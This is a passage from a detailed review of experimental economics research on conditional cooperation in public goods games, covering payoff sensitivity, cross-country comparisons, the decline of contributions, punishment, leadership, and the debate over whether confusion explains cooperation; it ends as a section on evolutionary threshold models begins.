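Baader, Gächter and colleagues (2022), in *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation*, studied conditional cooperation with a sequential prisoner's dilemma. The first player cooperates or defects, and the second player sees that choice before making their own. A conditional cooperator who moves second cooperates if the first player did and defects otherwise. Mutual cooperation always paid each player 500 points. If the second player defected against a cooperator, the second player earned 600 or 800 and the first player earned between 20 and 180. Mutual defection paid each player 200 or 400.

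Eight versions of the game combined these payoffs differently. The experimenters used the strategy method, and participants learned no results until the end. Those who finished were 106 workers on the online platform Amazon Mechanical Turk and 143 students at the University of Nottingham. The share of conditional cooperators ranged across games from 27% to 48% among the workers and from 28% to 48% among the students. Only 13% of the workers cooperated conditionally in all eight games, and another 13% free rode in all eight. For the students, the shares were 10% and 19%. The rest, more than 70% of each group, changed strategy at least once.

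Many of the changes corresponded to differences in the payoffs. People cooperated conditionally more often when defecting gained them less or cost the first player more. Among the online workers, 48% cooperated conditionally when defecting would have gained them 100 points and cost the first player 460, but only 27% did when it would have gained them 300 and cost the first player 320.

A fixed preference can produce this kind of change. Suppose a second player's satisfaction is

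(1 − ρ) × own payoff + ρ × first player's payoff

where ρ is the weight on the first player's payoff. This player returns cooperation if

ρ > gain / (gain + loss)

where the gain is what defection adds to the player's own payoff and the loss is what it takes from the first player. The required weight is 100/560, or 0.18, in the game where 48% cooperated conditionally, and 300/620, or 0.48, in the game where 27% did. Someone with a weight of 0.3 would therefore be a conditional cooperator in one game and a free rider in the other without any change of preference.

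Selfish people who make mistakes could produce a similar pattern, since they would make fewer mistakes when mistakes cost more. Baader and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which 97 second players each made choices in 64 games. For most players, that was enough to estimate how much weight the individual put on the other player's payoff and how much random error they made. About two thirds of the 97 had a significantly positive weight. Another 12% always chose the highest payoff for themselves, and 6% always cooperated.

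Baader and colleagues review several studies that repeat one game with unchanged payoffs, and the results are mixed on how stable people's behaviour is. Volk and colleagues measured the same people three times over five months in a public goods game. Half kept the same strategy throughout, and 71% of those were conditional cooperators. Gächter and colleagues repeated two versions of the game after four months and found that 66% and 59% of people kept their type. In a study by Muller and colleagues with five repetitions, 37% never changed. Two other studies, one of which repeated a sequential prisoner's dilemma three times within three months, found that conditional cooperation became less common with repetition.

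The percentages for stability over time and across payoffs are not directly comparable, because participants had seven chances to change strategy across the eight games but only one between the two sessions. If everyone were equally likely to keep their strategy from each game to the next, a probability of about 83% would leave roughly a quarter who never changed, as observed. That is higher than the 59–66% who kept their type over four months, but more consistency is to be expected when the eight games followed one another within half an hour. The stronger evidence that payoffs influence strategies is that the changes go in a predictable direction.

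Changes in payoffs may matter less across whole samples in public goods games. According to Baader and colleagues, Thöni and Volk pooled 17 experiments and found similar shares of conditional cooperators, although the experiments differed in group size and marginal per-capita return. But the overall share can stay steady while individuals change type in both directions, and no participant played under all the different conditions.

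A person's type partly carries over from one kind of game to another. Eichenseer and Moser (2023), in *Conditional cooperation*, compared a sequential prisoner's dilemma with a public goods game. The prisoner's dilemma identified conditional cooperators well but imperfectly predicted who would be selfish in the public goods game.

### Comparisons between societies

Most of this evidence comes from a few rich countries. Weber, Schulz and colleagues (2023) report in *The Behavioral Mechanisms of Voluntary Cooperation across Culturally Diverse Societies* that 16 of the 18 studies Thöni and Volk considered took place in the United States, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Austria, the Netherlands or Denmark. Experiments elsewhere have mostly given similar results. Martinsson and colleagues found comparable conditional cooperation in Colombia and Vietnam, as did Rustagi and colleagues in Ethiopian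 groups that manage forests together. Herrmann and Thöni found about the same share of conditional cooperators in Russia as Fischbacher and colleagues did in Zurich, although the other types were distributed differently.

People with similar schedules can contribute different amounts if they expect different contributions from others. Someone who gives three quarters of what they expect from the others gives 9 tokens if they expect 12, but only 3 if they expect 4. Weber and colleagues therefore measured schedules and expectations separately among students in the United States, the United Kingdom, Morocco and Turkey. Each student filled in a contribution table, made an unconditional contribution and guessed the others' average. The student's table entry for that guess is the predicted unconditional contribution. Fischbacher and Gächter had earlier used the same method to study why cooperation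 declines.

The American and British students contributed more than the Moroccan and Turkish ones. Their schedules differed little, but they expected more from others, and this difference in beliefs explained most of the gap in contributions. Predictions based on each student's schedule and guess about others' contributions also came close to actual contributions in all four countries. Since the students played once with anonymous partners, their expectations must have come from everyday life. In the World Values Survey, 5% of people in the United Kingdom and 6% in the United States said that most people try to take advantage of them, compared with 14% in Turkey and 20% in Morocco.

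Bigoni and colleagues, whose work Weber and colleagues also review, found the same pattern within Italy. Northerners and southerners were similarly willing to cooperate conditionally, but northerners expected more cooperation. These findings fit the threshold models, in which two groups with the same thresholds can reach very different levels of cooperation because they start with different expectations. They also suggest that telling people how much others contribute may raise contributions where people underestimate them, but it will not do so where others contribute little.

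Comparing students with students keeps age and education similar but doesn't show how whole populations behave. Kovacs and colleagues studied 7,236 people in Germany, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, the United Kingdom and the United States, using samples representative of each country's adults by age, gender and income. Participants filled in a shorter contribution table, with 11 rows, and played several other games, one of which counted for payment. In a trust game, they decided how much to return to a stranger who had sent them money that the experimenters tripled. People whose contributions rose more steeply with others' contributions tended to return more, especially when the stranger had sent little. But the amount they gave in a dictator game, where they could hand money to a stranger, explained more of the variation in what they returned than their contribution tables did.

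## Why cooperation declines among conditional cooperators

People who play the linear game repeatedly tend to start by contributing about half their money and end close to zero. Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, cite a survey of 12 such experiments in which average contributions began at 40% to 60% of the endowment, but 73% of the 1,042 participants gave nothing in the final round. If most people are conditional cooperators, this decline needs explaining, because a group whose members exactly matched each other's contributions would stay at half if it started there. Players may slowly learn that contributing loses them money. Fischbacher and Gächter instead trace the decline to people who give a little less than they expect others to give.

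### Schedules, beliefs and contributions

Fischbacher and Gächter had 140 students in Zurich fill in a contribution table for the 20-token linear game and play it for ten rounds. The groups of four changed every round so that nobody could build a reputation. In each round, students guessed how much the other three would give on average and earned a small bonus if they were close.

Half the sessions began with the contribution table and half with the ten rounds. The order did not significantly affect the schedules, so students who had just seen cooperation collapse were about as willing to match others as those who hadn't. Of the 140 students, 55% were conditional cooperators, 23% were free riders and 12% had hump-shaped schedules. According to a review chapter by Gächter (2007), *Conditional Cooperation*, contributions fell from 40% of the endowment in the first round to 10% in the last.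 Both contributions and students' guesses about others' contributions fell in all six sessions, but average contributions were almost always below the average guess.

Fischbacher and Gächter estimated how students revised their beliefs:

belief = 0.415 × others' last contribution + 0.569 × own last belief + 0.118

Someone who expected the others to give 10 tokens and saw them give 6 would expect about 8.3 in the next round. Beliefs therefore fall as contributions fall, but with a delay.

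The second rule is a straight line fitted to the average contribution table:

contribution = 0.956 + 0.425 × others' contribution

If everyone follows this line and expects the others to repeat their last contribution, a group whose members start by giving 8 tokens each then gives about 4.4, 2.8, 2.1 and 1.9 per person, and settles near 1.7. This is the fixed point, 0.956 / (1 − 0.425), where people give exactly what the others give. Above it they give less than the others, and below it slightly more. A group that starts at 20 tokens falls to 9.5, 5.0 and 3.1, and eventually settles at the same level. Because the slope is less than one, there is only one fixed point, so the group has no tipping point and starting higher only delays the decline.

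Real contributions fell more slowly than this, partly because beliefs lag behind what others give and partly because students gave more than their tables implied. Fischbacher and Gächter suggest that some may have hoped to encourage others to give. They estimate that a contribution equals 0.242 times the table entry for the student's belief, plus 0.666 times the belief, minus 0.473. For someone with the average table, this is about 0.77 times the belief, minus 0.24. The last column below applies this formula and the belief rule to a group that starts by giving 8 tokens and expecting 10.

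| Round | Average table, others expected to repeat | Estimated contributions and beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 2.5 |

The last column ends close to the 2 tokens that the students actually gave in round ten, and it would keep falling almost to zero if the game went on.

### Partial matching and free riders

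To find out which part of this process causes the decline, Fischbacher and Gächter simulated the experiment with different rules, keeping the real groupings and first-round choices. Some simulations replaced the students' schedules with exact matching, and some replaced the belief rule with naive beliefs, meaning that players expect others to repeat their last contribution.

| Contributions | Beliefs | Result |
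|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | Naive | Stable at 8 tokens |
| Exact matching | Estimated rule | Stable |
| Students' own schedules | Naive | Much faster decline than in the experiment |
| Students' own schedules | Estimated rule | Close to the experiment |

Contributions fell only when the simulated players used the students' own schedules, so partial matching caused the decline, not growing pessimism. The two weights in the belief rule add up to 0.984, so without the constant, beliefs among exact matchers would shrink by 1.6% a round, or at most 14% over the nine remaining rounds. With the constant, a group that started at 8 tokens would still be at 7.9 after those nine rounds.

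The close fit in the last row is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the belief rule and the weights come from the same ten rounds that the simulation reproduces. The simulation also predicts average contributions much better than individual ones, where its correlation is only 0.46. The contrast between exact matching and the students' schedules is more convincing, because the schedules come from a separate task.

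In two further simulations, every player had the average schedule. Contributions fell almost as before, except that they levelled off towards the end. Fischbacher and Gächter conclude that differences between people matter little and that free riders only speed up the decline. But the average schedule includes the free riders' zeros, so these simulations spread free riding evenly over the group instead of removing it.

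The published numbers imply that contributions would decline even without free riders, though more slowly and to a somewhat higher level. Thirty-two of the 140 students entered only zeros, so the average line for the other 108 must be 1.24 + 0.55 × others' contribution. If a group of such people started at 8 tokens, their contributions would fall to 5.6, then 4.4, then 3.6, and settle near 2.8.

Free riders would matter far more if everyone else matched exactly. In a group of three exact matchers and one free rider, the others' average contribution is only two thirds of each matcher's own. Each matcher therefore contributes a third less every round, going from 20 to 13.3 to 8.9. Partial matching is enough to cause a decline, but free riders can also cause one when everyone else matches exactly.

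Free riders may also reduce cooperation by making contributions unequal. Cheung (2013), in *New insights into conditional cooperation and punishment from a strategy method experiment*, asked 123 people in groups of three to choose a contribution for every combination of the other two members' contributions, rather than just for each average. People gave less when the same average came from unequal contributions, for example 2 and 6 instead of 4 and 4. A standard model of inequality aversion makes the stronger prediction that nobody will give more than the lower of the two contributions.

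An experiment by Falk, Fischbacher and Gächter, which Gächter also reviews, shows that the same person adjusts contributions to different groups at once. Each of 126 people belonged to two groups of three for 20 rounds, with different partners in each group. In a given round, most people gave more to the group that had given more in the previous round.

### Gradual and sudden decline

Threshold players would respond to the same disappointments by contributing in full until too few others did, then stopping entirely. Suppose ten players each contribute 20 tokens as long as at least six of the other nine do. If one, two or three players stop for good, the rest carry on, because each still sees at least six others contributing. When a fourth stops, the remaining six each see only five others contributing, and all of them quit in the next round. If one of ten exact matchers stopped for good,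 the other nine would start giving less in the next round, but their contributions would fall gradually, from 20 tokens each to 17.8, then 15.8, and about 6 after ten rounds.

Contributions drop this sharply only if agents have similar thresholds. The ten agents described earlier each need a different number of others to contribute, from zero to nine. Once the agent who needs nobody stops, the number of contributors falls by only one each round, even though each agent switches from contributing everything to contributing nothing. A smooth decline in a group therefore doesn't prove that its members adjust their contributions gradually to match others'.

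Laboratory data show both patterns. In Fischbacher and Gächter's reshuffled groups, contributions declined gradually, as partial matching predicts. Gächter also describes an experiment with Christian Thöni in which groups of three stayed together for ten rounds. Their contributions stayed high until round eight, then dropped to low levels in the last two rounds. The players probably cut back because they knew the end was near and had less to gain from keeping their partners' goodwill. A threshold response would also produce a sudden drop, but only after the others' contributions had fallen, and they had not.

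Averaging over groups can also hide sudden drops. Suppose ten groups all start at 20 tokens and one more drops to zero after each round. The average falls by a steady 2 tokens a round, though no group declines gradually. Fehr and Gächter list separate results for ten fixed groups, which vary widely. Overall, contributions averaged 7.5 tokens over ten rounds and ended at 3.2, but one group averaged 10.6 and ended at 1.0, while another averaged 7.0 and ended at 5.8.

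Even a single group's average can be misleading. The group with the highest final contribution averaged 6.3 tokens with a standard deviation of 9.5, and the only contributions that fit both numbers are 20, 5, 0 and 0. One member was still contributing the full endowment while two contributed nothing.

On balance, the reshuffled groups are better evidence of how people react to one another, because reputation matters little there. Their results favour gradual decline, but researchers would have to follow individual players within each group to rule out a mixture of thresholds.

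### Punishment

A group of partial matchers can keep cooperating if something else keeps contributions, and therefore expectations, high. Fehr and Gächter tested punishment with 112 students, who played ten rounds with it and ten without. In the rounds with punishment, players saw what each group member had contributed and could then assign punishment points. Each point cut the target's earnings for that round by 10%. The punisher paid one token for one point and 30 tokens for ten.

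In the final round, students in reshuffled groups gave an average of 12.3 tokens with punishment and 1.9 without. In fixed groups they gave 18.2 and 3.2. When punishment followed ten rounds without it, contributions jumped in the first round, before anyone had been punished, so the prospect of punishment was enough to raise them. When the experimenters removed punishment, contributions dropped at once.

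Punishment also makes free riding less profitable. In fixed groups, people who gave 14 to 20 tokens less than the others' average received an average of 6.8 punishment points. That would reduce a lone free rider's earnings from 44 tokens to about 14, less than half the 32 they would earn by contributing in full. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the rise in contributions came from conditional cooperators who expected others to give more and how much came from selfish players who feared a penalty.

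Punishment had smaller effects in newer experiments, which covered far more versions of the game. For *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025), Alsobay, Rand and colleagues ran 360 conditions with 7,100 people, varying features such as group size, number of rounds and whether players could chat. Punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of the endowment, and from 74% to 82% in a second set of experiments. In Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups, it had raised the average over all ten rounds from 37% to 85%. Contributions had less room to rise in the newer study because people already gave nearly three quarters of their endowment without punishment.

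Higher contributions did not always leave groups better off, because punishment costs both the punisher and the punished player money. Alsobay and colleagues measured earnings on a scale where 0 means that nobody contributes and 1 means that everyone contributes fully. On average, punishment lowered the score from 0.71 to 0.63 in the first set of experiments and from 0.72 to 0.68 in the second, although the second drop was not quite statistically significant. The effect varied widely between conditions in the second set. At the extremes, punishment lowered the score from 0.72 to 0.40 in one condition and raised it from 0.63 to 0.81 in another. Whether players could communicate was the best predictor of how punishment would affect earnings.

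Jin, Spadaro and Balliet (2024), in *Institutions and Cooperation*, compared 2,340 results from public goods games and prisoner's dilemmas. They estimate that sanctions (rewards or punishments) would raise a cooperation rate of 50% to about 58% in reshuffled groups and 63% in fixed ones.

### Sorting cooperators together

Conditional cooperators should also do better if they know they are playing with one another. In the experiment by Gächter and Thöni, 105 people first played a single round in groups of three. The experimenters then put the three highest contributors together, then the next three, and so on, and told everyone what their new partners had given. Nobody knew about the sorting when they chose their first contribution, so a high contribution was a credible sign of willingness to cooperate.

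Gächter reports that the top third of groups cooperated almost fully until the second-to-last round. They gave significantly more than the most cooperative third of groups in the unsorted version of the experiment, so sorting did more than group generous people together. Even the bottom groups, whose members had almost all given nothing in the first game, contributed something until the final round. They may have done so to encourage one another, since they had no cooperators to exploit.

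The evidence from other experiments is less clear. *Group formation and cooperation in social dilemmas* (Guido, Robbett and Romaniuc, 2019) surveys 62 papers and pools data from some of them. One version of its abstract reports, from 241 groups in nine papers, that cooperation persisted when people chose their partners with the support of other institutions, but not when experimenters sorted them. Another version reports no difference in cooperation between the two methods. Both could be true if one refers to the trend and the other to the average level. However, cooperation persisted in Gächter and Thöni's top groups even though the experimenters had sorted them.

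Sorting people by type would not be enough to sustain cooperation if the types are defined loosely. Contributions would still decline in a group made up entirely of partial matchers, as the line for the 108 students shows. Gächter and Thöni's top groups consisted largely of people who had given all their tokens in the first game.

### Leading by example

In another kind of experiment, one member contributes first and the others see the amount before they choose. *Leading-by-example* (Eisenkopf and Kölpin, 2023) combined the original data from 14 such studies, all with randomly chosen leaders. Eleven of these also had groups without a leader (369 groups in all), and in those eleven, having a leader raised contributions by 11 to 13 percentage points. Groups without a leader gave 37.9% of their money on average.

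Leaders may also slow the decline. Contributions fell by about one percentage point per round without a leader and by roughly half a point less with one, but this difference is not statistically significant if one of the eleven studies is left out.

An experiment by Gächter and Elke Renner shows that leaders influence contributions partly by changing what followers expect from one another. The more the leader gave in the first round, the more followers expected other followers to give. In later rounds, these expectations depended more on what the other followers had given in the previous round than on the leader's contribution. A leader who starts low therefore has trouble raising contributions later.

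Followers only partly match a leader's contributions, just as they only partly match one another's. Eisenkopf and Kölpin estimate that followers give about 0.7 tokens more for each extra token from the leader. Eichenseer (2023), in *Leading-by-example in public goods experiments*, reports that followers' average contribution is 79% of the leader's. These results are consistent because 0.7 is a slope and 79% is a ratio of averages. In Eisenkopf and Kölpin's data, followers gave 47.8% of their money and leaders 59.6%, a ratio of 80%. Because leaders contribute more, they earn less than their followers.

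Leading by example is also a weaker remedy than sanctions. Jin and colleagues found no link between sequential choice and cooperation across studies, though their comparison was not limited to games with a leader. In a laboratory experiment by Gürerk and colleagues (2018), rewards and punishments each raised contributions more than a leader's example did, and adding the example to either brought no further increase.

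## Whether conditional cooperation is a norm, a preference or a mistake

A student who enters 10 in the contribution table for when the others give 10 on average may dislike earning more than they do, want to repay their generosity, or think that people ought to match what others give. The student may also have misread the game and believe that matching earns the most money. The table looks the same in every case, so researchers have tried to tell these explanations apart by changing who the other players are, what people learn after each round and how much contributions earn.

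### Giving to computers

Houser and Kurzban (2002), in *Revisiting kindness and confusion in public goods experiments*, grouped each human player with computers to remove social motives, and the players knew their partners were computers. No other person gains from a contribution in such a group, so a player who understands the linear game and cares only about money and other people should keep every token.

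Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, found that people divide into the same types when they play with computers as when they play with humans. Those who misunderstood how to maximise their income cooperated more, and standard control questions did not guarantee understanding. If this is right, many people classified as conditional cooperators in earlier experiments may simply have thought that the most profitable choice depended on what the others gave.

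In *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference*, Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin (2022) compared 845 people's contribution schedules with human and computer partners. They classed 76% as conditional cooperators with humans and 69% with computers. Only 7% cooperated conditionally with humans and free rode with computers, as a player who understands the payoffs and cares about others would, while 65% cooperated conditionally with both. Among those who faced the computers first, 73% cooperated conditionally with them, so this behaviour was not just a habit carried over from the game with humans.

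The schedules also shifted with the default contribution, which has no effect on the payoffs. When the default was zero, 14% free rode with humans and 30% with computers. When the default was the full endowment, nobody free rode with humans and 2% did with computers. These groups had just 64 people each, but a settled preference should not depend much on a default.

The computer test assumes that giving to a computer must be a mistake. Nielsen, Thielmann and colleagues (2021) question this in *Kindly Confused?* because, in two studies, "social" variables predicted how much people cooperated with computers. Some people may know that nobody benefits and still share out of habit, which would be closer to an internalised norm than to a misunderstanding.

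### Learning from earnings

Fischbacher and Gächter attribute the decline in contributions to partial matching. But players usually see both their own earnings and the others' contributions, and they could be reacting to either. In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) separated the two by varying what different groups saw after each round. The 616 participants, mostly students in Lausanne, played nine rounds of the 20-token game in fixed groups of four.

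| Shown after each round | Groups | Decline per round (percentage points of endowment) | Groups with a significant downward trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 | about 1.0 | 24% |
| Others' contributions | 53 | 1.9 | 36% |
| Own earnings | 40 | 3.6 | 70% |
| Both | 40 | about 3.4 | 65% |

Contributions fell 1.7 points a round faster when people saw their earnings than when they saw what others gave (95% confidence interval: 0.6 to 2.7 points).

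A player who understands the game can work out the others' total contribution from their own earnings, and vice versa. If a player contributed 10 tokens, kept 10 and earned 24, the pool paid them 14, which means it held 35 tokens and the others gave 25. Showing earnings to players who already see the others' contributions should therefore change nothing if they understand the game, but it nearly doubled the rate at which contributions declined.

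This is good evidence that many players learn about the payoffs as they go, but weaker evidence against conditional cooperation. Contributions fell about 0.9 points a round faster among people who saw the others' contributions than among people who saw nothing. Burton-Chellew and Guérin call this effect negligible because it is not statistically significant. But the comparison has only 21 groups, and the confidence interval runs from 0.5 points slower to 2.2 points faster, so the effect could be larger than the 1.7 points on which the main conclusion is based. Seeing their earnings may also remind players who already understand the game what cooperation costs them.

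The learning account has wider support. *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation* (Burton-Chellew and West, 2021) reports that this account fits the speed at which contributions fell across 237 published games better than the rival account does.

Before the nine rounds, each person in Lausanne also played one round with three computers that chose at random. In this round, 82% contributed something, and the average contribution was 8.2 tokens, or 41% of the endowment. In another round with computers after the main game, the average was between 27% and 35%, depending on the treatment. Disappointment with other people cannot explain this drop.

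At the end of their experiment, Burton-Chellew and Guérin asked participants whether a player who wants to earn the most in a single round should decide according to what the others contribute. The right answer is no, but 72% answered "yes" or "sometimes". Of the 153 people who answered correctly, 75 had just given money to computers. Some of them may have believed that a fixed contribution earns the most whatever the others do, an error that the question would not reveal. Others may have known that contributing would lose them money and done it anyway, in which case the computer test overstates confusion.

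Participants also chose one of four descriptions of their motives in the rounds with humans. Of the 568 who were asked, 54% chose making as much money as possible for themselves and 28% chose avoiding unequal outcomes. Participants who chose the selfish answer could still be conditional cooperators in a fixed group, because matching others' contributions can keep them contributing.

### Two comprehension questions

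Wang, Li and colleagues argued the opposite in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games* (2024). They gave participants extra training and required them to answer every quiz question correctly before starting. By their measure, only 2.5% of participants in one experiment and 4% in another then misunderstood the game. Participants contributed significantly more when playing with humans than with computers, and the mix of player types differed between the two conditions. Wang and colleagues conclude that social preferences drive contributions to humans, and suggest that social norms may be the main motive for contributions to computers.

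The low figures depend on how Wang and colleagues measured understanding. They asked participants how much they should contribute to earn the most if the other members had contributed 30 units in total (the correct answer is zero). Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West had earlier asked whether the contribution that earns a player the most in a given round depends on what the others contribute (it does not). Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, point out that 74% of participants in the second of the 2024 experiments got this older question wrong. Judged by Wang and colleagues' question, 4% of the same participants were confused.

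The newer question tests a single case, while the older one tests a general rule. Suppose someone mistakes the linear game for a step-level game in which the group needs 30 units. That person would keep everything if the others had given 30 but contribute if the others were slightly short, and so would answer the newer question correctly and the older one wrongly. Strømland and colleagues give another example, a player who thinks the others can still respond to a contribution within the same round.

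Wang and colleagues consider the older question not directly relevant to whether people misunderstand the game. Some people who understand the payoffs may indeed get it wrong. A participant who matches others' contributions out of fairness could answer "yes" after skimming over the words about maximising earnings. Thinking about future rounds is a less likely reason for wrong answers, since the Lausanne version specified a one-round game and 72% still answered incorrectly.

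Wang and colleagues also found no significant link between wrong answers to the older question and people's types. Strømland and colleagues object that 72 participants are too few to detect one. If 74% of the 72 were wrong, only about 19 were right, and the two groups' shares of conditional cooperators would have to differ by roughly 26 percentage points to reach significance. Their letter also cites a much larger experiment by Fosgaard, Hansen and Wengström, who asked 2,042 people a question similar to the newer one, also after a quiz. About 40% got it wrong, and their mix of types differed substantially from that of the people who got it right.

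Two of those researchers, Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), note in their own letter, *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, that the 2024 experiments had no comparison group with less training, so nobody can tell how much the training helped. Participants still gave substantial amounts to computers. In the larger experiment, participants took a six-item test, with payment for correct answers, on what is best for the player and for the group. They made errors about both, and the number of errors depended on whether the experimenters described the game as giving to a pool or taking from it.

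In *Reply to Strømland et al.*, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that experimenters should minimise confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation, and they take the same position in *Reply to Fosgaard and Wengström*. This is sensible advice for new experiments, but it does not tell us how much confusion affected the thousands of schedules already collected.

Later work has not settled the disagreement. In *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, Struwe, Blanco and Walker (2024) side with the view that confusion does not explain contributions, and report that only 2.8% of their participants said they had not fully understood the task. This is weak evidence because people who misunderstand a game usually don't realise it.

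### Removing one motive at a time

Katuščák and Miklánek avoid the problem of computer partners by keeping every group human. They had 191 students in Prague fill in a contribution table four times, for a game with 10 tokens and a marginal per-capita return of 0.75. The tables looked alike, but the numbers in their rows meant different things:

- In the standard table, each row is an average of what the other three members chose to give.
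- In another, three people outside the group chose the amounts that the other members contribute. The amounts say nothing about the members' own intentions, so there is no kindness to return.
- In a third, a computer picks the others' contributions at random. No human behaviour remains to conform to, but the others still earn real money, so a person who dislikes inequality has a reason to respond.
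- In the last, each row is an average of three random numbers unrelated to anyone's contribution. Nobody who understands the table has any reason to respond to them.

The slope in the next table is the average number of extra tokens people gave for each one-token rise in the number shown.

| Numbers in the rows | Motive removed at this step | Slope | Conditional cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members' own choices | None | 0.494 | 57.6% |
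| Outsiders' choices | Reciprocity | 0.492 | 56.0% |
| Random contributions | Conformity | 0.440 | 52.9% |
| Unrelated random numbers | Inequality aversion | 0.322 | 40.8% |

Each drop in the slope measures the effect of the motive just removed. Reciprocity accounts for less than 1% of the original slope, conformity for about a tenth and inequality aversion for almost a quarter, though the effect of conformity is only marginally statistically significant. About two thirds of the slope remains when the numbers are irrelevant. Katuščák and Miklánek attribute this mainly to confusion and to anchoring, the tendency to shift one's answer towards an irrelevant number.

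The same students filled in all four tables, so some may have missed the differences between them. Katuščák and Miklánek therefore gave the first and last tables to separate groups. The unexplained share was then 59%, and 45% among people who showed a strong understanding of the instructions.

Even 45% may be too high, because the calculation assumes that the effects of the motives add together. People may instead rely on an irrelevant number mostly when they have no better guide. Anchoring would then matter less in the standard table, where fairness gives them a reason to respond. The near absence of reciprocity is harder to dismiss, because students gave almost identical answers whether or not the amounts reflected their partners' intentions.

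### What people consider appropriate

A shared norm would also make people match others' contributions. Kölle and Quercia (2021), in *The Influence of Empirical and Normative Expectations on Cooperation*, measured the norm separately from behaviour. In Cologne, 64 people played a linear public goods game with 20 tokens and a marginal per-capita return of 0.5. Another 179 people, who did not play, rated how socially appropriate each possible contribution was, on a scale from −1 to 1. A rater could earn €10 by choosing the same rating as most other raters, so the ratings reflect what people think others approve of rather than their private opinions.

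When raters knew what the others had contributed, they always rated exact matching as most appropriate, even when the others gave nothing. Giving one token less than the others was mildly acceptable, with a rating of 0.16, but giving two less was not. Raters disapproved of giving at least five tokens more than the others, though they were more lenient about giving too much than giving too little. Ratings fell as contributions moved further from what the others gave, so the norm is to match others' contributions rather than to switch at a threshold.

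When raters did not know what the others gave, they rated a full contribution highest, at 0.69, and giving nothing lowest, at −0.79. The share who considered a contribution appropriate rose from 42% at nine tokens to 77% at ten, which was half the endowment. Despite rating a full contribution highest, raters expected players to give only 10.3 tokens on average, and the players gave 9.6.

Kölle and Quercia then tested whether the ratings predict what players did. In their model, a player's satisfaction with a contribution is

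own payoff + γ × appropriateness

where γ is the weight that the player puts on following the norm. For the contribution table, this model fits much better than one with money alone. The estimates imply that moving up one of the six categories on the scale, for example from "somewhat appropriate" to "appropriate", was worth about 2.7 tokens to the average player. At a net cost of half a token per token contributed, that would justify giving about five tokens more.

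The ratings did not help explain what players gave in the game where they did not know the others' contributions. People agreed that everyone should give everything, but few expected that to happen or gave everything themselves. This fits the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account of social norms, in which people want to follow a norm only if they believe that most others follow it and think they should too. It also fits the simpler explanation that players match what they expect others to give, since those who expected about half would give about half.

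The study establishes that people recognise a norm of matching, but it cannot show that the norm causes them to match, since people who match because they dislike inequality might well call matching appropriate too.

### Matching only when it helps the group

In the linear game, every extra token raises the group's earnings, so a thoughtful matcher and a mechanical one fill in the same table. Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022), in *The sophistication of conditional cooperators*, added three games in which matching can make everyone worse off. In the simplest, a player who keeps k of 20 tokens earns, in pounds,

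1.18k − 0.03k² + 0.4 × (total contributions)

Each further token kept is worth less than the one before. A selfish player does best by keeping 13 and contributing 7, whatever the others do. If the others each give 3 or each give 12, the earnings are:

| Others each give | Player gives | Player earns | Each other member earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | £16.67 | £17.79 |
| 3 | 3 (matching) | £16.19 | £16.19 |
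| 12 | 7 | £27.47 | £24.72 |
| 12 | 12 (matching) | £26.72 | £26.72 |

Matching a contribution of 3 costs everybody money, but matching a contribution of 12 costs the player 75 pence and gives each of the others £2. In the other two games, as the others' average contribution rises from 0 to 20, the selfish best choice falls from 9 to 4 in one game and rises from 4 to 11 in the other.

About a quarter of participants were strong conditional cooperators, who matched the others' average contribution exactly or almost exactly in the linear game. In the new games, most of them matched only when doing so raised the group's earnings. When matching would have hurt everyone, they made the contribution that earned them the most, even in the games where they had to work out a different contribution for each average.

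People who misunderstood the payoffs would be unlikely to manage this. A dislike of inequality does not explain it well either. A player who gives 7 while the others give 3 ends up £1.12 behind each of them, so someone who minded being behind would give less. Someone who enjoyed giving for its own sake would give more than 7 even when the others gave little. Fallucchi and colleagues conclude that these people follow a social norm of cooperation.

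The result covers a majority of a quarter of the participants, which could be as few as one person in eight. It provides little evidence about people who match others' contributions loosely or only in part. The confusion detected in other experiments and the inequality aversion that Katuščák and Miklánek measured may both be concentrated among these people. On present evidence, the label "conditional cooperator" probably covers some people who knowingly follow a norm, some who dislike unequal earnings and many who are unsure how the game works.

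### Which motives need an observer

Both sides of the confusion dispute accept that most people enter higher contributions when others contribute more. They disagree about why, and the reason affects what people will do when nobody is watching.

Unlike a strategic contributor, someone who dislikes unequal earnings has a reason to keep matching others' contributions in private, because they will know about the inequality even if nobody else does. Someone who follows a norm of matching may have internalised it, or may only want to avoid looking greedy. People who fill in contribution tables anonymously have little reason to worry about looking greedy, but the experimenter still sees their answers.

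Confusion complicates the test for internalisation. Someone who wrongly believes that matching others' contributions earns them more will match even when unobserved, and lose money by it, just as someone who has internalised a norm would. Their behaviour should diverge once they have seen their earnings for several rounds, because only the mistaken player then has a reason to change. An experimenter who finds people contributing in private therefore also has to check that they know what it costs them. A costly rule that is too simple to misunderstand makes a cleaner test than a public goods game.

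## Which thresholds survive evolutionary competition

Evolutionary models give each agent a fixed rule without modelling its motives. Rules that earn more spread, because successful agents have more offspring or others copy them. In a one-round linear game with randomly formed groups, contributors always earn less than free riders and die out. Threshold cooperators can survive if groups play repeatedly or if cooperators tend to meet one another. Which threshold does best depends on how groups form and what agents can observe.

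### Spreading from rarity

In *The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups*, Boyd and Richerson (1988) studied whether threshold cooperators can spread in a population of defectors. A reciprocator in their model contributes in the first round and continues as long as at least Θ group members, itself included, contributed in the previous round. Defectors never contribute.

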